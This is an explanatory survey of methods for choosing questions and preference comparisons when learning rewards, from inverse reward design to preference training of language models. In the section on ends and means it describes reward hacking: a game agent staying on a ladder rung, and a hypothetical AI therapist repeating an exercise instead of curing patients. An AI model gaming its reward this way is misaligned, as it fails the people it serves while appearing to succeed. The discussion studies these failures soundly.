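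This uncertainty helps only if the robot accounts for it when planning. If a lava square is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximises the average may cross it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample possible rewards from its beliefs and plan as if each square had the lowest reward that any sample gave it. The robot reliably avoided lava in simple maps where a feature identified each terrain, and also when it received only 50 raw measurements per square and had no feature for lava. All the methods did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

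A robot this cautious also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to further progress.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for choosing those questions. In its example, Alice wants a cheap flight but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her shopping assistant's reward until it picks the flight she likes best, a $7 non-stop. The finished reward penalises price and stopovers but not overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly picked one during testing. The assistant later buys her an overnight flight she doesn't want.

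Inverse reward design would leave the assistant unsure about overnight flights, which is correct but doesn't tell it what to buy. The active version replaces Alice's trial and error with a series of questions:

1. For each small set of proxy rewards, predict how likely Alice would be to pick each one under every candidate for the intended reward, using the formula above.
2. Offer Alice the set with the highest expected information gain.
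3. She picks the reward that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment.
4. Update the candidates' probabilities and return to the first step.

The rewards on offer don't have to lead to Alice's favourite flight. For example, the assistant can usefully ask her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stopovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. If the flights are otherwise alike, Alice picks the second, because it is only $2 more and she would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight. The assistant learns something about her aversion to overnight flights that it could not learn from her favourite flight.

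The arithmetic is simplest when Alice makes no mistakes. Four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits. A question with two options splits them into those under which she would choose the first and those under which she would choose the second.

| Division of the four candidates | Average entropy left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four and none | 2.00 bits | 0 |
| Three and one | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
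| Two and two | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |

Two even divisions would identify the intended reward among the four candidates. But if three of them favour the same flight in training, letting Alice choose any reward divides the candidates three and one. When her choice indicates one of the three, repeating the question gives no further information. A question restricted to rewards that lead to worse flights might divide those three into two and one, which would provide another 0.92 bits.

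Mindermann and colleagues asked 20 questions per experiment, with a program answering for the designer. In one task, the assistant chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, a robot moved around a grid with 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. Most experiments had a million candidate rewards, an entropy of 19.9 bits. An answer to a question with five options provides at most 2.3 bits, so even an error-free designer would have to answer at least nine questions to identify the right reward.

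Small questions, which ask the designer to choose from a few rewards, worked better than offering every available reward, even when the few were picked at random. The larger choice was more informative at first, but small random questions led to lower regret in new environments after as few as five answers. Questions chosen by information gain did substantially better still, and their lead over random ones grew as the remaining uncertainty narrowed. The method often recovered the true reward completely. A pool of 100 rewards contains about 75 million sets of five, but the method did not need to search them all. Building a set one reward at a time takes roughly 500 evaluations, and it worked as well as taking the best of 10,000 random sets.

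Real designers may struggle to compare rewards that differ in many ways. An alternative is to fix most of the reward's weights and ask the designer to set the rest, perhaps by moving a slider and watching how the behaviour changes. Such questions worked well even when the designer set only one weight, particularly when the method chose both that weight and the values of the others.

The questions can also be simpler than the reward they help to find. In one experiment, the intended reward contained hundreds of terms for interactions between features, while every question offered only weighted sums of single features. The method still did better than asking random questions, because the update depends on the behaviour a proxy produces, not its formula. When the researchers also restricted the candidate rewards to weighted sums, which excluded the intended reward, the system assigned high probability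 to its answer but performed badly in new environments.

The program that answered for the designer used the same model of human choice and the same error rate that the method assumed, so these results are a best case. The method also still cannot learn about lava if the training environment has none.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) moved the questions to the environments a robot meets in use, which the robot collects in batches. For each batch, the method chooses a question, and the designer answers it separately for every environment. The updated probabilities carry over to the next batch, and the robot plans cautiously while it is still unsure.

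With questions about only one environment, performance approached the optimum after about 50 answers, but the method never fully identified the reward. The batch version identified it after 10 answers in the fastest run (one question answered in ten environments) and 30 in the slowest (six questions in five environments each). When every batch introduced new features, the method needed about 40 answers. Asking for a single answer to cover the whole batch failed because a reward can be the best option in one environment and the worst in another.

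These answers were also simulated. The cautious planner sometimes ignored its task and stayed near the start, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". Caution is still necessary, because the robot has to encounter lava before anyone can ask about it.

### Choosing where an expert should act

People often find it easier to demonstrate a task than to compare rewards for it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward that would explain an expert's actions. Ordinary demonstrations seldom include the rare situations that matter most for safety, so in active versions, the program chooses the situations and the expert demonstrates what to do in them.

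Most such methods ask what the expert would do at a single moment. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is awkward for a task like driving, where it is more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label hundreds of unrelated snapshots. Their method asks for whole demonstrations and chooses where each should start:

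1. Draw a sample of rewards from the current beliefs.
2. For every possible starting point, simulate how the expert would act under each of those rewards.
3. Compare how probable each simulated demonstration is under the reward that produced it with its average probability under all the sampled rewards.
4. Average the logarithm of that ratio to get the expected information gain, and ask the expert to begin at the starting point where it is highest.

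They tested this in a small grid where the program was given the locations of water, mud and lava but not how bad each was. One corner was a "jail" that nobody could leave. All five actions had the same result there, so the simulated expert chose among them at random. This made each action as unpredictable as possible, with an entropy of 2.3 bits, but the expert would have acted the same way under any reward, so the expected information gain was zero. An earlier method chose demonstrations by how unpredictable the expert's actions would be, so it started every one in the jail and gained no information about the reward.

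Bajgar and colleagues' method left less uncertainty about the reward than choosing starting points at random or using the other methods they tried, and its policies earned more reward. The same held in a second grid, where every square had its own random reward. Both tests were small, with 10 and 16 random sets of rewards, and both gave the program the simulated expert's error rate.

One demonstration was more informative than one action, but demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and the same number of separately chosen actions was more informative than one demonstration. In the grid with water, mud and lava, a single action was often nearly as useful as a whole demonstration, because almost all the information came from a few squares. The better use of an expert's time depends on whether the expert finds nine unrelated decisions harder than one continuous run.

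Changing the starting point cannot help if nothing in the environment separates the candidates. Bajgar and colleagues mention work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who instead choose how the environment responds to actions. This gives a designer more ways to create a distinguishing example.

### Asking only about differences that affect behaviour

Information gain about a reward counts every unknown part of it, including parts that never affect what the system does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that using it to choose questions wastes some of them, because many settings of the weights give the same reward and many rewards lead to the same behaviour.

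Suppose a delivery robot knows that the penalty for crossing each square of grass is either 1 or 5, and that the same is true of gravel. All four combinations are equally likely. Grass lies across the robot's usual route, and the robot should go around it only if the penalty for grass is 5. The robot never goes near gravel. If answers are always correct, the robot can expect to gain 1 bit of information by asking about either material, but only the answer about grass affects its route.

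Ellis and colleagues score a question by how similar the remaining candidates are likely to be once someone has answered it:

score(Q) = average over answers of E[f(R, R′)]

R and R′ are two rewards drawn independently from the updated beliefs, and f measures how alike they are in the respect the designer cares about. For the delivery robot, f could be 1 if both rewards lead to the same route and 0 otherwise. The average starts at 0.5. It rises to 1 after the question about grass but stays at 0.5 after the question about gravel. Ordinary information gain is this score with a particular choice of f.

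They tested three versions of f. The first measures whether two rewards predict the same answers to comparisons. The second measures whether they rank behaviours alike, and the third is a standard distance between reward functions. In each experiment, the system asked its questions in one setting and used the reward in another:

- In a synthetic task with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the second setting.
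- In a simulation of a robot feeding a patient, the system learned where to hold the spoon with one model of arm and then used another.
- In a text task, it learned about writing quality from comments on a Reddit forum about pets' health and applied the result to a philosophy forum.

The new scores beat information gain in all three tasks, by up to 85%. The best f was usually the one that matched the measure of success, but in the text task, the f for predicting answers to comparisons eventually worked better even when the goal was to rank comments. A program supplied the answers, as in most of this work, and about 95% of them agreed with the true reward. Ellis and colleagues did not extend the method to rewards represented by large neural networks, which they leave to future work.

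Their score, like EPIG, which is designed for useful predictions, depends on the situations the designer supplies. The system will not ask the designer about a difference between goals that never appears in those situations.

### Telling ends from means

A person's choice can also fit two goals because people choose some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may prefer ice cream but choose vegetables for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream. Offering her a choice between vegetables and an equally healthy ice cream would distinguish the two cases.

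Standard methods for learning from comparisons assume that when people compare two short stretches of behaviour, they add up the reward within each. But people also consider what is likely to happen next, so they may favour a stretch that ends in a promising position even if it has earned no reward yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps in this way, the standard method will, with unlimited data, learn how promising each position is and treat that as the position's reward. This holds for any set of such comparisons that links all the positions, so choosing among them more carefully would not help.

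Rewarding a system for making progress can be disastrous, though it might seem harmless. Their proof uses an example with three positions. From a waiting position worth 0, the system has a small chance at each step of reaching an intermediate position worth −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which is worth a large amount, and then return to waiting.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the waiting position is 1% per step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it assigns 5 to the intermediate position. Under the learned reward, the full cycle earns about 1.03 per step, while staying at the intermediate position earns 5. The system therefore stays there forever and receives −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result. The error is dangerous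 because the system can collect the false reward at every step but reach the goal only occasionally.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. Its learned reward was high for moving up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung and never finished the level. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the AI were rewarded for each short period in which a patient resisted a compulsion, it could get more reward by repeating that exercise indefinitely than by curing the patient. They do not propose a remedy. A remedy would presumably start with a model of choice that represents expected future benefits separately, along with questions like the one about healthy ice cream, in which the means no longer leads to the end.

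### When the model of the person is wrong

All these methods interpret answers through a model of how people choose, and the active ones also use it to choose the questions. If the model is wrong, the chosen questions can give worse results than random ones. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) investigates when this happens.

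Suppose the true relationship between x and y is y = x², for x between 0 and 1, but the learner assumes y = bx and estimates b. If the measurement noise is the same everywhere, the most informative measurement is always at x = 1, where b has the largest effect on y. With enough data there, the learner settles on b = 1, and its predictions have an average squared error of 0.033 over the whole range. Measurements at random points would give b = 0.75 and an error of 0.0125. If the learner had correctly assumed y = bx², it would have found the true relationship even by measuring only at x = 1.

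Sloman and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated study of people's preferences. Each question asked whether a person would accept a gamble with some chance of winning one amount and otherwise losing another. The learner assumed that people follow expected utility theory, weighing each outcome by its actual probability. When the simulated people followed that theory, the learner reached the same accuracy faster with chosen questions than with random ones. When they instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, chosen questions led to worse predictions than random ones, averaged over 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each. The harm was generally greater when the learner's model fitted the simulated people less well.

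One remedy is to assume that people's answers are noisier than they seem, which reduced the harm in the preference study. In an experiment with curves, assuming ten times as much noise removed the harm almost entirely. This helped mainly because the learner drew weaker conclusions from the data. The learner did nearly as well when the researchers kept the original choice of measurements and changed only the assumed noise. But learning takes longer this way, which defeats part of the purpose of choosing questions. Sloman and colleagues also recommend testing whether the model fits, using more flexible models, and including some exploratory questions that the model would not have chosen.

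More recent methods guard against a wrong model when choosing questions or updating on the answers. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the choice as a game against an opponent who can alter the learner's model up to a fixed limit, and picks the experiment that remains most informative in the worst case. The limit is necessary because an unrestricted opponent could make every answer uninformative about the unknown quantity. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the usual probability of the data with a more forgiving measure of fit. In its experiments, this matched standard design when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

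A learner with a correct model can also reach wrong conclusions if it has mistaken expectations about something it isn't trying to learn. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) studies such unknowns, for example how accurately a person perceives the options on a screen.

Suppose a learner assigns equal probabilities to a person preferring A or B. It assigns an 80% probability to the person understanding the answer buttons and answering correctly 90% of the time, and a 20% probability to the person having the buttons reversed and answering correctly only 10% of the time. Asking which option the person prefers then has an expected information gain of 0.17 bits. But if the person actually prefers A and has the buttons reversed, the answer will usually be "B", and the log probability the learner assigns to A will fall by 0.79 bits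 on average. Repeating the question won't fix this, because "prefers A, buttons reversed" and "prefers B, buttons understood" predict the same answers. The learner's probability for A will settle at 20%.

A question with a known answer would distinguish the two. It provides no information about A and B, so a learner that chooses questions only for what they reveal about A and B would never ask it. But it has an expected gain of 0.36 bits about the buttons, and the learner needs that information to interpret everything else.

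Sloman and colleagues looked for this effect by drawing 10,000 possible truths from the learner's starting beliefs. Learning moved the learner away from the truth in 25% of cases in a model of preferences, 42% in a model that added up several correlated influences, and 58% in a more flexible model, although estimation error probably inflated the last figure. In all three settings, the most informative questions about the learner's target were poor for learning about the other unknowns. They propose a score that measures how much the learner can expect to learn about those other unknowns. A learner could alternate between this score and the usual one, but they have not yet tested that strategy in practice.

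## Choosing preference comparisons for language models

When developers of language models ask people for feedback, they most often ask which of two answers is better. Some use the replies to fit a reward model. Others train the language model directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO). Either way, developers have to choose which pairs of answers to show. The intended goal is usually something like giving correct and helpful answers. Length is a typical proxy, because better answers are often longer.

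### What a comparison can reveal

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden reward r and assumes that people's choices depend on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to every answer's reward would leave every choice as likely as before.

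Features that always differ together cause a similar problem. Suppose an answer's reward is a × quality + b × length, and in every pair one answer is both one unit better and one unit longer. The reward gap is then always a + b. A labeller who cares only about quality (a = 0.4, b = 0) and one who cares only about length (a = 0, b = 0.4) both pick the better, longer answer 60% of the time, so we can't tell them apart however many of these comparisons we collect.

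Fisher information puts a number on what a comparison can teach. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, defines it as how much a single observation reveals about an unknown parameter. Its inverse is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. For one comparison, it is

I = p(1 − p) · xxᵀ

Here p is the probability that the first answer wins, and x lists the differences between the two answers, so x is (1, 1) when the first answer is one unit better and one unit longer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.09 when one answer has a 90% chance of winning, and 0.01 at 99%, so the model learns little from a comparison with an obvious winner. The matrix xxᵀ determines which combination of weights the comparison measures, which is a + b when x is (1, 1).

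A comparison between evenly matched answers can still be uninformative. If the answers are nearly identical, x is close to (0, 0), and the choice between them reveals almost nothing. A good short answer and a poor long one may be just as evenly matched, but their x is (1, −1), so the choice provides evidence about a − b, which separates a labeller who wants quality from one who wants length.

### D-optimal design

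Information from separate comparisons is additive, so a designer can sum the matrices for a whole set. D-optimal design means choosing the set whose summed matrix has the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. For a two-by-two matrix, the determinant is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. The table gives the determinant for 100 near-even comparisons, some of which set length against quality.

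| Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | Diagonal entries | Other entries | Determinant | Standard error of a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 | unlimited |
| 99 | 1 | 25 | 24.5 | 24.75 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 225 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 625 | 0.28 |

In the first row, the determinant would still be zero after a million labels. A single comparison that sets length against quality raises it to 24.75, but the standard error of a − b is about 2, far too large to tell 0.4 from −0.4. The formula is only rough with so little evidence. An even split raises the determinant to 625 and lowers the standard error to 0.28, which is small enough to separate the two labellers fairly well.

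D-optimal design can find these comparisons without anyone identifying length as a proxy. The slides give a simple formula for how much one more comparison adds to the logarithm of the determinant:

gain = log(1 + p(1 − p) · xᵀΣx)

Σ is the current uncertainty about the weights. Suppose the learner starts with a variance of 1 for each weight and has seen 99 comparisons in which the better answer was longer. Another such comparison would add 0.01, while the first comparison in which the better answer was shorter would add 0.41.

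This works well because quality and length are the only features and each has its own weight. In a real reward model, the features are numbers from the last layer of a neural network, and Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Like expected information gain, the determinant does not give more weight to separating length from quality than to separating two harmless ways of formatting a list. The calculation also assumes that the features stay fixed, but developers usually train the whole network. Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

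### Which answer wins, and by how much

G-optimal design, which is related to D-optimal design, minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair's reward gap. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that both designs are poorly suited to preference learning for another reason. Both criteria depend only on the size of the uncertainty, but a reward model mainly has to predict which answer people prefer, and that depends on whether the gap is positive or negative.

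Suppose the plausible range for the gap is 0.5 to 2.5 for one pair of answers and −0.2 to 0.4 for another. G-optimal design would focus on the first pair because its range is wider, even though the whole range is above zero and the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun would ask about the second pair, because its range includes zero and either answer could still be better.

Their ideal design divides the labelling budget among the pairs so as to minimise

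the largest value, over all pairs, of (uncertainty about the gap) / |true gap|

Without the denominator, this would be close to G-optimal design. With it, pairs whose answers are nearly equal in reward get more of the budget. The true gaps are unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds:

1. Collect some labels using a G-optimal design and estimate every gap.
2. Set aside the pairs whose estimated gap is clearly above or below zero.
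3. Choose new labels that will best settle the remaining pairs, update the estimates, and repeat with a finer threshold until no pairs remain.
4. Ask again about all the pairs queried in step 3, and fit the final reward model to the new labels only.

The last step roughly doubles the number of labels that the main rounds need. Zhao and Jun include it because their statistical guarantee doesn't cover labels that the algorithm chose based on earlier ones. With this step, they prove that the algorithm has a high probability of predicting the winner of every pair correctly. They also prove that the main term in the number of labels is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method, although the constant grows with the size of the largest gap.

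They also propose a simpler rule, which always asks about the pair with the highest value of

(half the width of the plausible range) − |estimated gap|

The two pairs above score 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the rule picks the second. To show how many labels this can save, Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d separate features, where each pair tests one feature. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A method based on G-optimal design keeps requesting labels for every pair until the hardest is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The simple rule drops each easy pair once it is settled and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

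The advantage was smaller on real data. Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's public set of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, with features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by their rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained using five alternatives, including random choice. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. When the reward models picked the best of eight new answers, two larger reward models also rated the picks of those trained with the rule higher on average, though some differences were within the margin of error.

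In the length example, this rule would immediately choose to compare a better short answer with a worse long one, because the earlier labels don't determine which of them wins. But its goal is only to predict the winners in the available pool. If the better answer is longer in every pair there, the algorithm can determine every winner, meet its guarantee and stop, while the reward model may still score answers by length alone.

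### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

All of this concerns the reward model, but developers care about the language model they train with it. Zhao and Jun leave open how improvements in the reward model carry over to the language model. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested this at a larger scale. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported high performance with far fewer queries when an algorithm chose the queries while fitting a reward model, but they kept the language model fixed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both models together.

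They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned to follow instructions but had no preference training, and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects from writing to mathematics. Their method handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. A reward model with 100 heads predicts who would win each pair. Each head gives its own probability.
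3. For each prompt, the method selects the pair for which those probabilities vary most and gets a label for it.
4. The new labels update the reward model and all its heads.
5. The reward model's scores update the language model, which then writes the answers for the next 64 prompts.

Each head combines a small network with fixed random weights and another that learns, so the heads start out different. The variance in the third step measures how much the heads disagree, which is similar to what BALD measures. It is zero if all the heads give an answer a 50% chance, and 0.16 if half of them give it 90% and half give it 10%.

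One prompt was to classify a remark about the water content of vegetables as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them could teach the model almost nothing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

Asghari and colleagues measured success by win rate, the probability that a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's, averaged across 1,000 prompts kept out of training. They compared their method with offline training, in which the original model writes all the answers, then developers fit the reward model once and use it to train the language model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

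That comparison changes several things at once. Besides choosing its pairs, the full method keeps collecting answers from the latest version of the language model. It also adds a small constant to every training signal to stop online training from collapsing after a while, as earlier versions did. To separate these effects, the researchers also ran the online method with two of the 16 answers picked at random. On their curves, this version did much better than offline training, and choosing the pairs by disagreement brought another large improvement. They describe both gains as enormous, but the tenfold figure applies only to the combination, so choosing the pairs accounts for an unspecified part of it.

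The paper also mentions a 1,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^−b

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. They then read off that a million labels under their method would match a billion offline. Offline training stopped at 200,000 labels in the experiment, so the projection extends its curve 5,000-fold. Together with the tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, it implies that every doubling of labels under the new method is worth about 4.5 times as many offline labels, all the way to a billion. Small errors in b would change that greatly.

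The labels in the experiment came from a simulator instead of people. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgements. It turned its scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner also assumed. Real people get tired, misread answers and disagree with one another. Sloman and colleagues found that a wrong model of human choice can make selected questions worse than randomly picked ones, so the saving could be smaller with real labellers.

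### No gain over random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing comparisons. The researchers trained four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, in which the current model writes the answers and is trained directly on the comparisons. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples for each. Automatic judges from four families labelled the pairs: DeBERTa, a weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, a reward model for safety; and OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

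The researchers compared random pairs with pairs chosen in two stages. They first kept the prompts on which the language model's answers had the highest entropy, meaning that the answers were least predictable from the model's own probabilities. From those, they took the pairs with the largest margin between the two answers' implicit rewards. In DPO, an answer's implicit reward reflects how much more likely training has made it. The table shows some of the win rates against the starting model, averaged over three runs.

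| Task and judge | Language model | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Llama-3.2-3B | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| Instruction following, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% |
| Instruction following, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

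Neither method was consistently better. In the fifth row, the results for random pairs varied so much between runs that the difference is weak evidence for either method. In the last row, the model trained on chosen pairs did no better than the model it started from.

Choosing pairs was also slow. Each cycle of collecting a comparison and updating the model took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random pairs. The extra computing may add little to the expense of a label from a doctor, but it adds a lot to that of a label from an automatic judge.

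Oh and colleagues did find one possible benefit of choosing pairs. They tested each model's general abilities on seven standard benchmarks before and after training. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points with random pairs under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa, but its scores hardly changed with chosen pairs. Results varied widely between runs, because some collapsed and others didn't. The team sees the effect most clearly in Gemma-2B, although Llama-3.2-3B also lost 11.5 points with random pairs under DeBERTa and only 0.9 with chosen ones. But on instruction following under DeBERTa, Llama lost 9.4 points with chosen pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. With three runs per setting, this is weak evidence that choosing pairs makes training more stable.

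### Why the two results differ

The two experiments used different baselines. DeepMind's tenfold figure compares its method with offline training, whereas Oh and colleagues' baseline was already an online method with random pairs. The fair comparison is with DeepMind's own online version that used random pairs. Choosing pairs still improved on that version, so the difference in baselines explains only part of the conflict.

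Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs of answers from modern language models are informative enough because the models learn so much in pretraining. This is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's result, since DeepMind's 9-billion-parameter model was also extensively pretrained and was larger than any model Oh and colleagues tested. They acknowledge that their finding may not hold for much larger models and that they tested only one selection rule.

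The selection rule seems the most likely explanation. Suppose a reward model has two heads, one scoring by quality and the other by length, and each gives the response it scores higher a 95% chance of winning. The table shows how three rules would score three pairs. The margin is the difference in reward between the two responses in a pair, for a single model that averages the two heads.

| Pair | Quality head | Length head | Variance between heads | Entropy of the label | Margin |
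|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good long answer v poor short one | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.29 bits | 2.9 |
| Good short answer v poor long one | 95% | 5% | 0.20 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two nearly identical answers | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

Only the middle pair separates quality from length. DeepMind's rule selects it because the variance between heads is highest there. Uncertainty about the label cannot distinguish it from the third pair. The margin rule selects the first pair, on which both heads already agree, and ranks the middle pair joint last. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison with a large margin also provides little information because its winner is predictable. At a margin of 2.9, p(1 − p) is about 0.05, a fifth of its maximum.

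Choosing high-entropy prompts doesn't correct for this. A language model's answers can be unpredictable because the prompt allows many good ones, as a request for a poem does, even when there is no doubt about what makes an answer good. Choosing prompts can also narrow the range of subjects in training. DeepMind's method used every prompt and chose only which pair of answers to compare.

Other differences may matter too. DeepMind used an explicit reward model, and its researchers could not get competitive results with methods like DPO, which update the language model without one. They also had 20 times as many prompts. Nobody has compared the two selection rules using the same models, labels and training method, so the rule's effect is still an inference from how the scores work.

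A third study shows that a selection rule can improve results without measuring disagreement between candidate goals. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) chose prompts with high preference variance, meaning that one reward model predicted clear winners among the possible pairs of answers. "How to hack a computer?" has high variance because some answers comply and others refuse, while "Are you an AI assistant?" has low variance because all the answers say much the same. They prove that low-variance prompts can produce only small updates in direct preference optimization (DPO). A model trained on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, did better on standard benchmarks than one trained on the whole set.

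This variance is calculated across pairs of answers using a single reward model, so it doesn't measure how much different reward models disagree about a pair. A model learns a lot from prompts with high variance, but it may not learn the right thing. If the reward model scored answers by length, prompts with both very long and very short answers would rank highest.

### What a win rate leaves out

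DeepMind's study and Oh and colleagues' study both measured success mainly by win rate under an automatic judge, so neither shows whether the chosen labels separate the intended goal from a proxy. In DeepMind's study, the simulator that supplied the training labels also scored the final answers. If the simulator slightly favored long answers, a method that learned its preferences faster would also learn to write long answers faster, which would raise the method's win rate.

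In an extreme example, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B against the safety judge Beaver and tracked its answers to 16 prompts. The average answer shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500, every answer was empty, and the win rate had passed 70%. An empty answer is harmless, but a model that gives one to every question is useless. The benchmark tests exposed collapses of this kind, so they are worth reporting alongside win rates. But they can miss a proxy, because a model can keep its general abilities and still pursue the wrong goal.

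Even with a perfect judge, test prompts that resemble the training prompts would not reliably separate the intended goal from a proxy. If better answers are nearly always longer, a language model that aims for length will win most of its comparisons, just as the CoinRun agent did well while the coin stayed at the right-hand end.

DeepMind's rule could plausibly find comparisons that separate the intended goal from a proxy, since it selects pairs on which the heads disagree. But the heads share one underlying network, so they may all score by length. They would then agree on a pair with a good short answer and a poor long one, and the rule would skip it. A direct test would need a known proxy, a comparison between chosen and random examples, and a final test in which the proxy favors the worse answer.

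### Tests with the proxy reversed

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Selective Tie Learning*. They used ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature. To make each tie, they took the preferred answer from an ordinary comparison and changed only the spurious feature, for example by removing its emojis. They then randomly labelled one of the two versions the winner. Because the labels are random, a model that has learned to favour emojis gets about half of them wrong, and training pushes it towards indifference to emojis.

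The information matrix shows why this can work. A tie between a long and a short answer of equal quality has x = (0, 1). Adding one such tie to 99 comparisons in which the better answer is longer raises the matrix's determinant from zero to 6.2. The tie adds a quarter as much as a comparison between a good short answer and a poor long one would, but nobody has to judge it. By contrast, earlier theory by some of the same researchers shows that a model can keep relying on spurious features however many ordinary comparisons a developer collects.

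Moya and colleagues asked which ties to use. They first trained a model on the ordinary comparisons alone, then measured how large a reward gap it gave each tie. The correct gap is zero, so a large one reveals a mistake. If the gap is m, a tie's expected effect in their simplified model is proportional to

m · tanh(m/2)

A tie with no gap has no effect, and one with a gap of 4 should reduce the reliance about eight times as much as one with a gap of 1. The rule picks the ties with the largest gaps, and finding them only requires running the model on each answer.

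They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with two tasks. In the first, the model recommended hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, apart from some random variation, but seven other details, such as the building's age, also correlated with quality in training. In the second, the safer of two answers was always better, and in training it usually had more emojis. The final tests reversed both correlations, so the better hotel tended to have the details associated with worse hotels in training, and the safer answer had fewer emojis.

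| Task | 500 random ties | 500 chosen ties | Chosen ties needed to beat 750 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 300 |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 500 |

The percentages show how often the model preferred the better option in the reversed test. The advantage shrinks as the budget approaches the full pool of ties, because both methods then use nearly the same ties. A rule that takes more compute, because it estimates how each tie would change the whole model, did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis.

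Oh and colleagues used the same kind of reward margin without success. With a tie, the designer knows that the right margin is zero, so a large margin always indicates an error. In an ordinary pair, one answer may really be much better, so a large margin may be correct.

The experiment shows that the choice of examples can make a large difference to whether a language model follows a proxy. But the researchers knew the spurious features beforehand and used that knowledge to build the ties. They did not test whether any method could find the proxy on its own, and they note that natural preference data would require ways to change a spurious feature without changing an answer's quality. This is easy for emojis but harder for length, because shortening an answer can make it worse.

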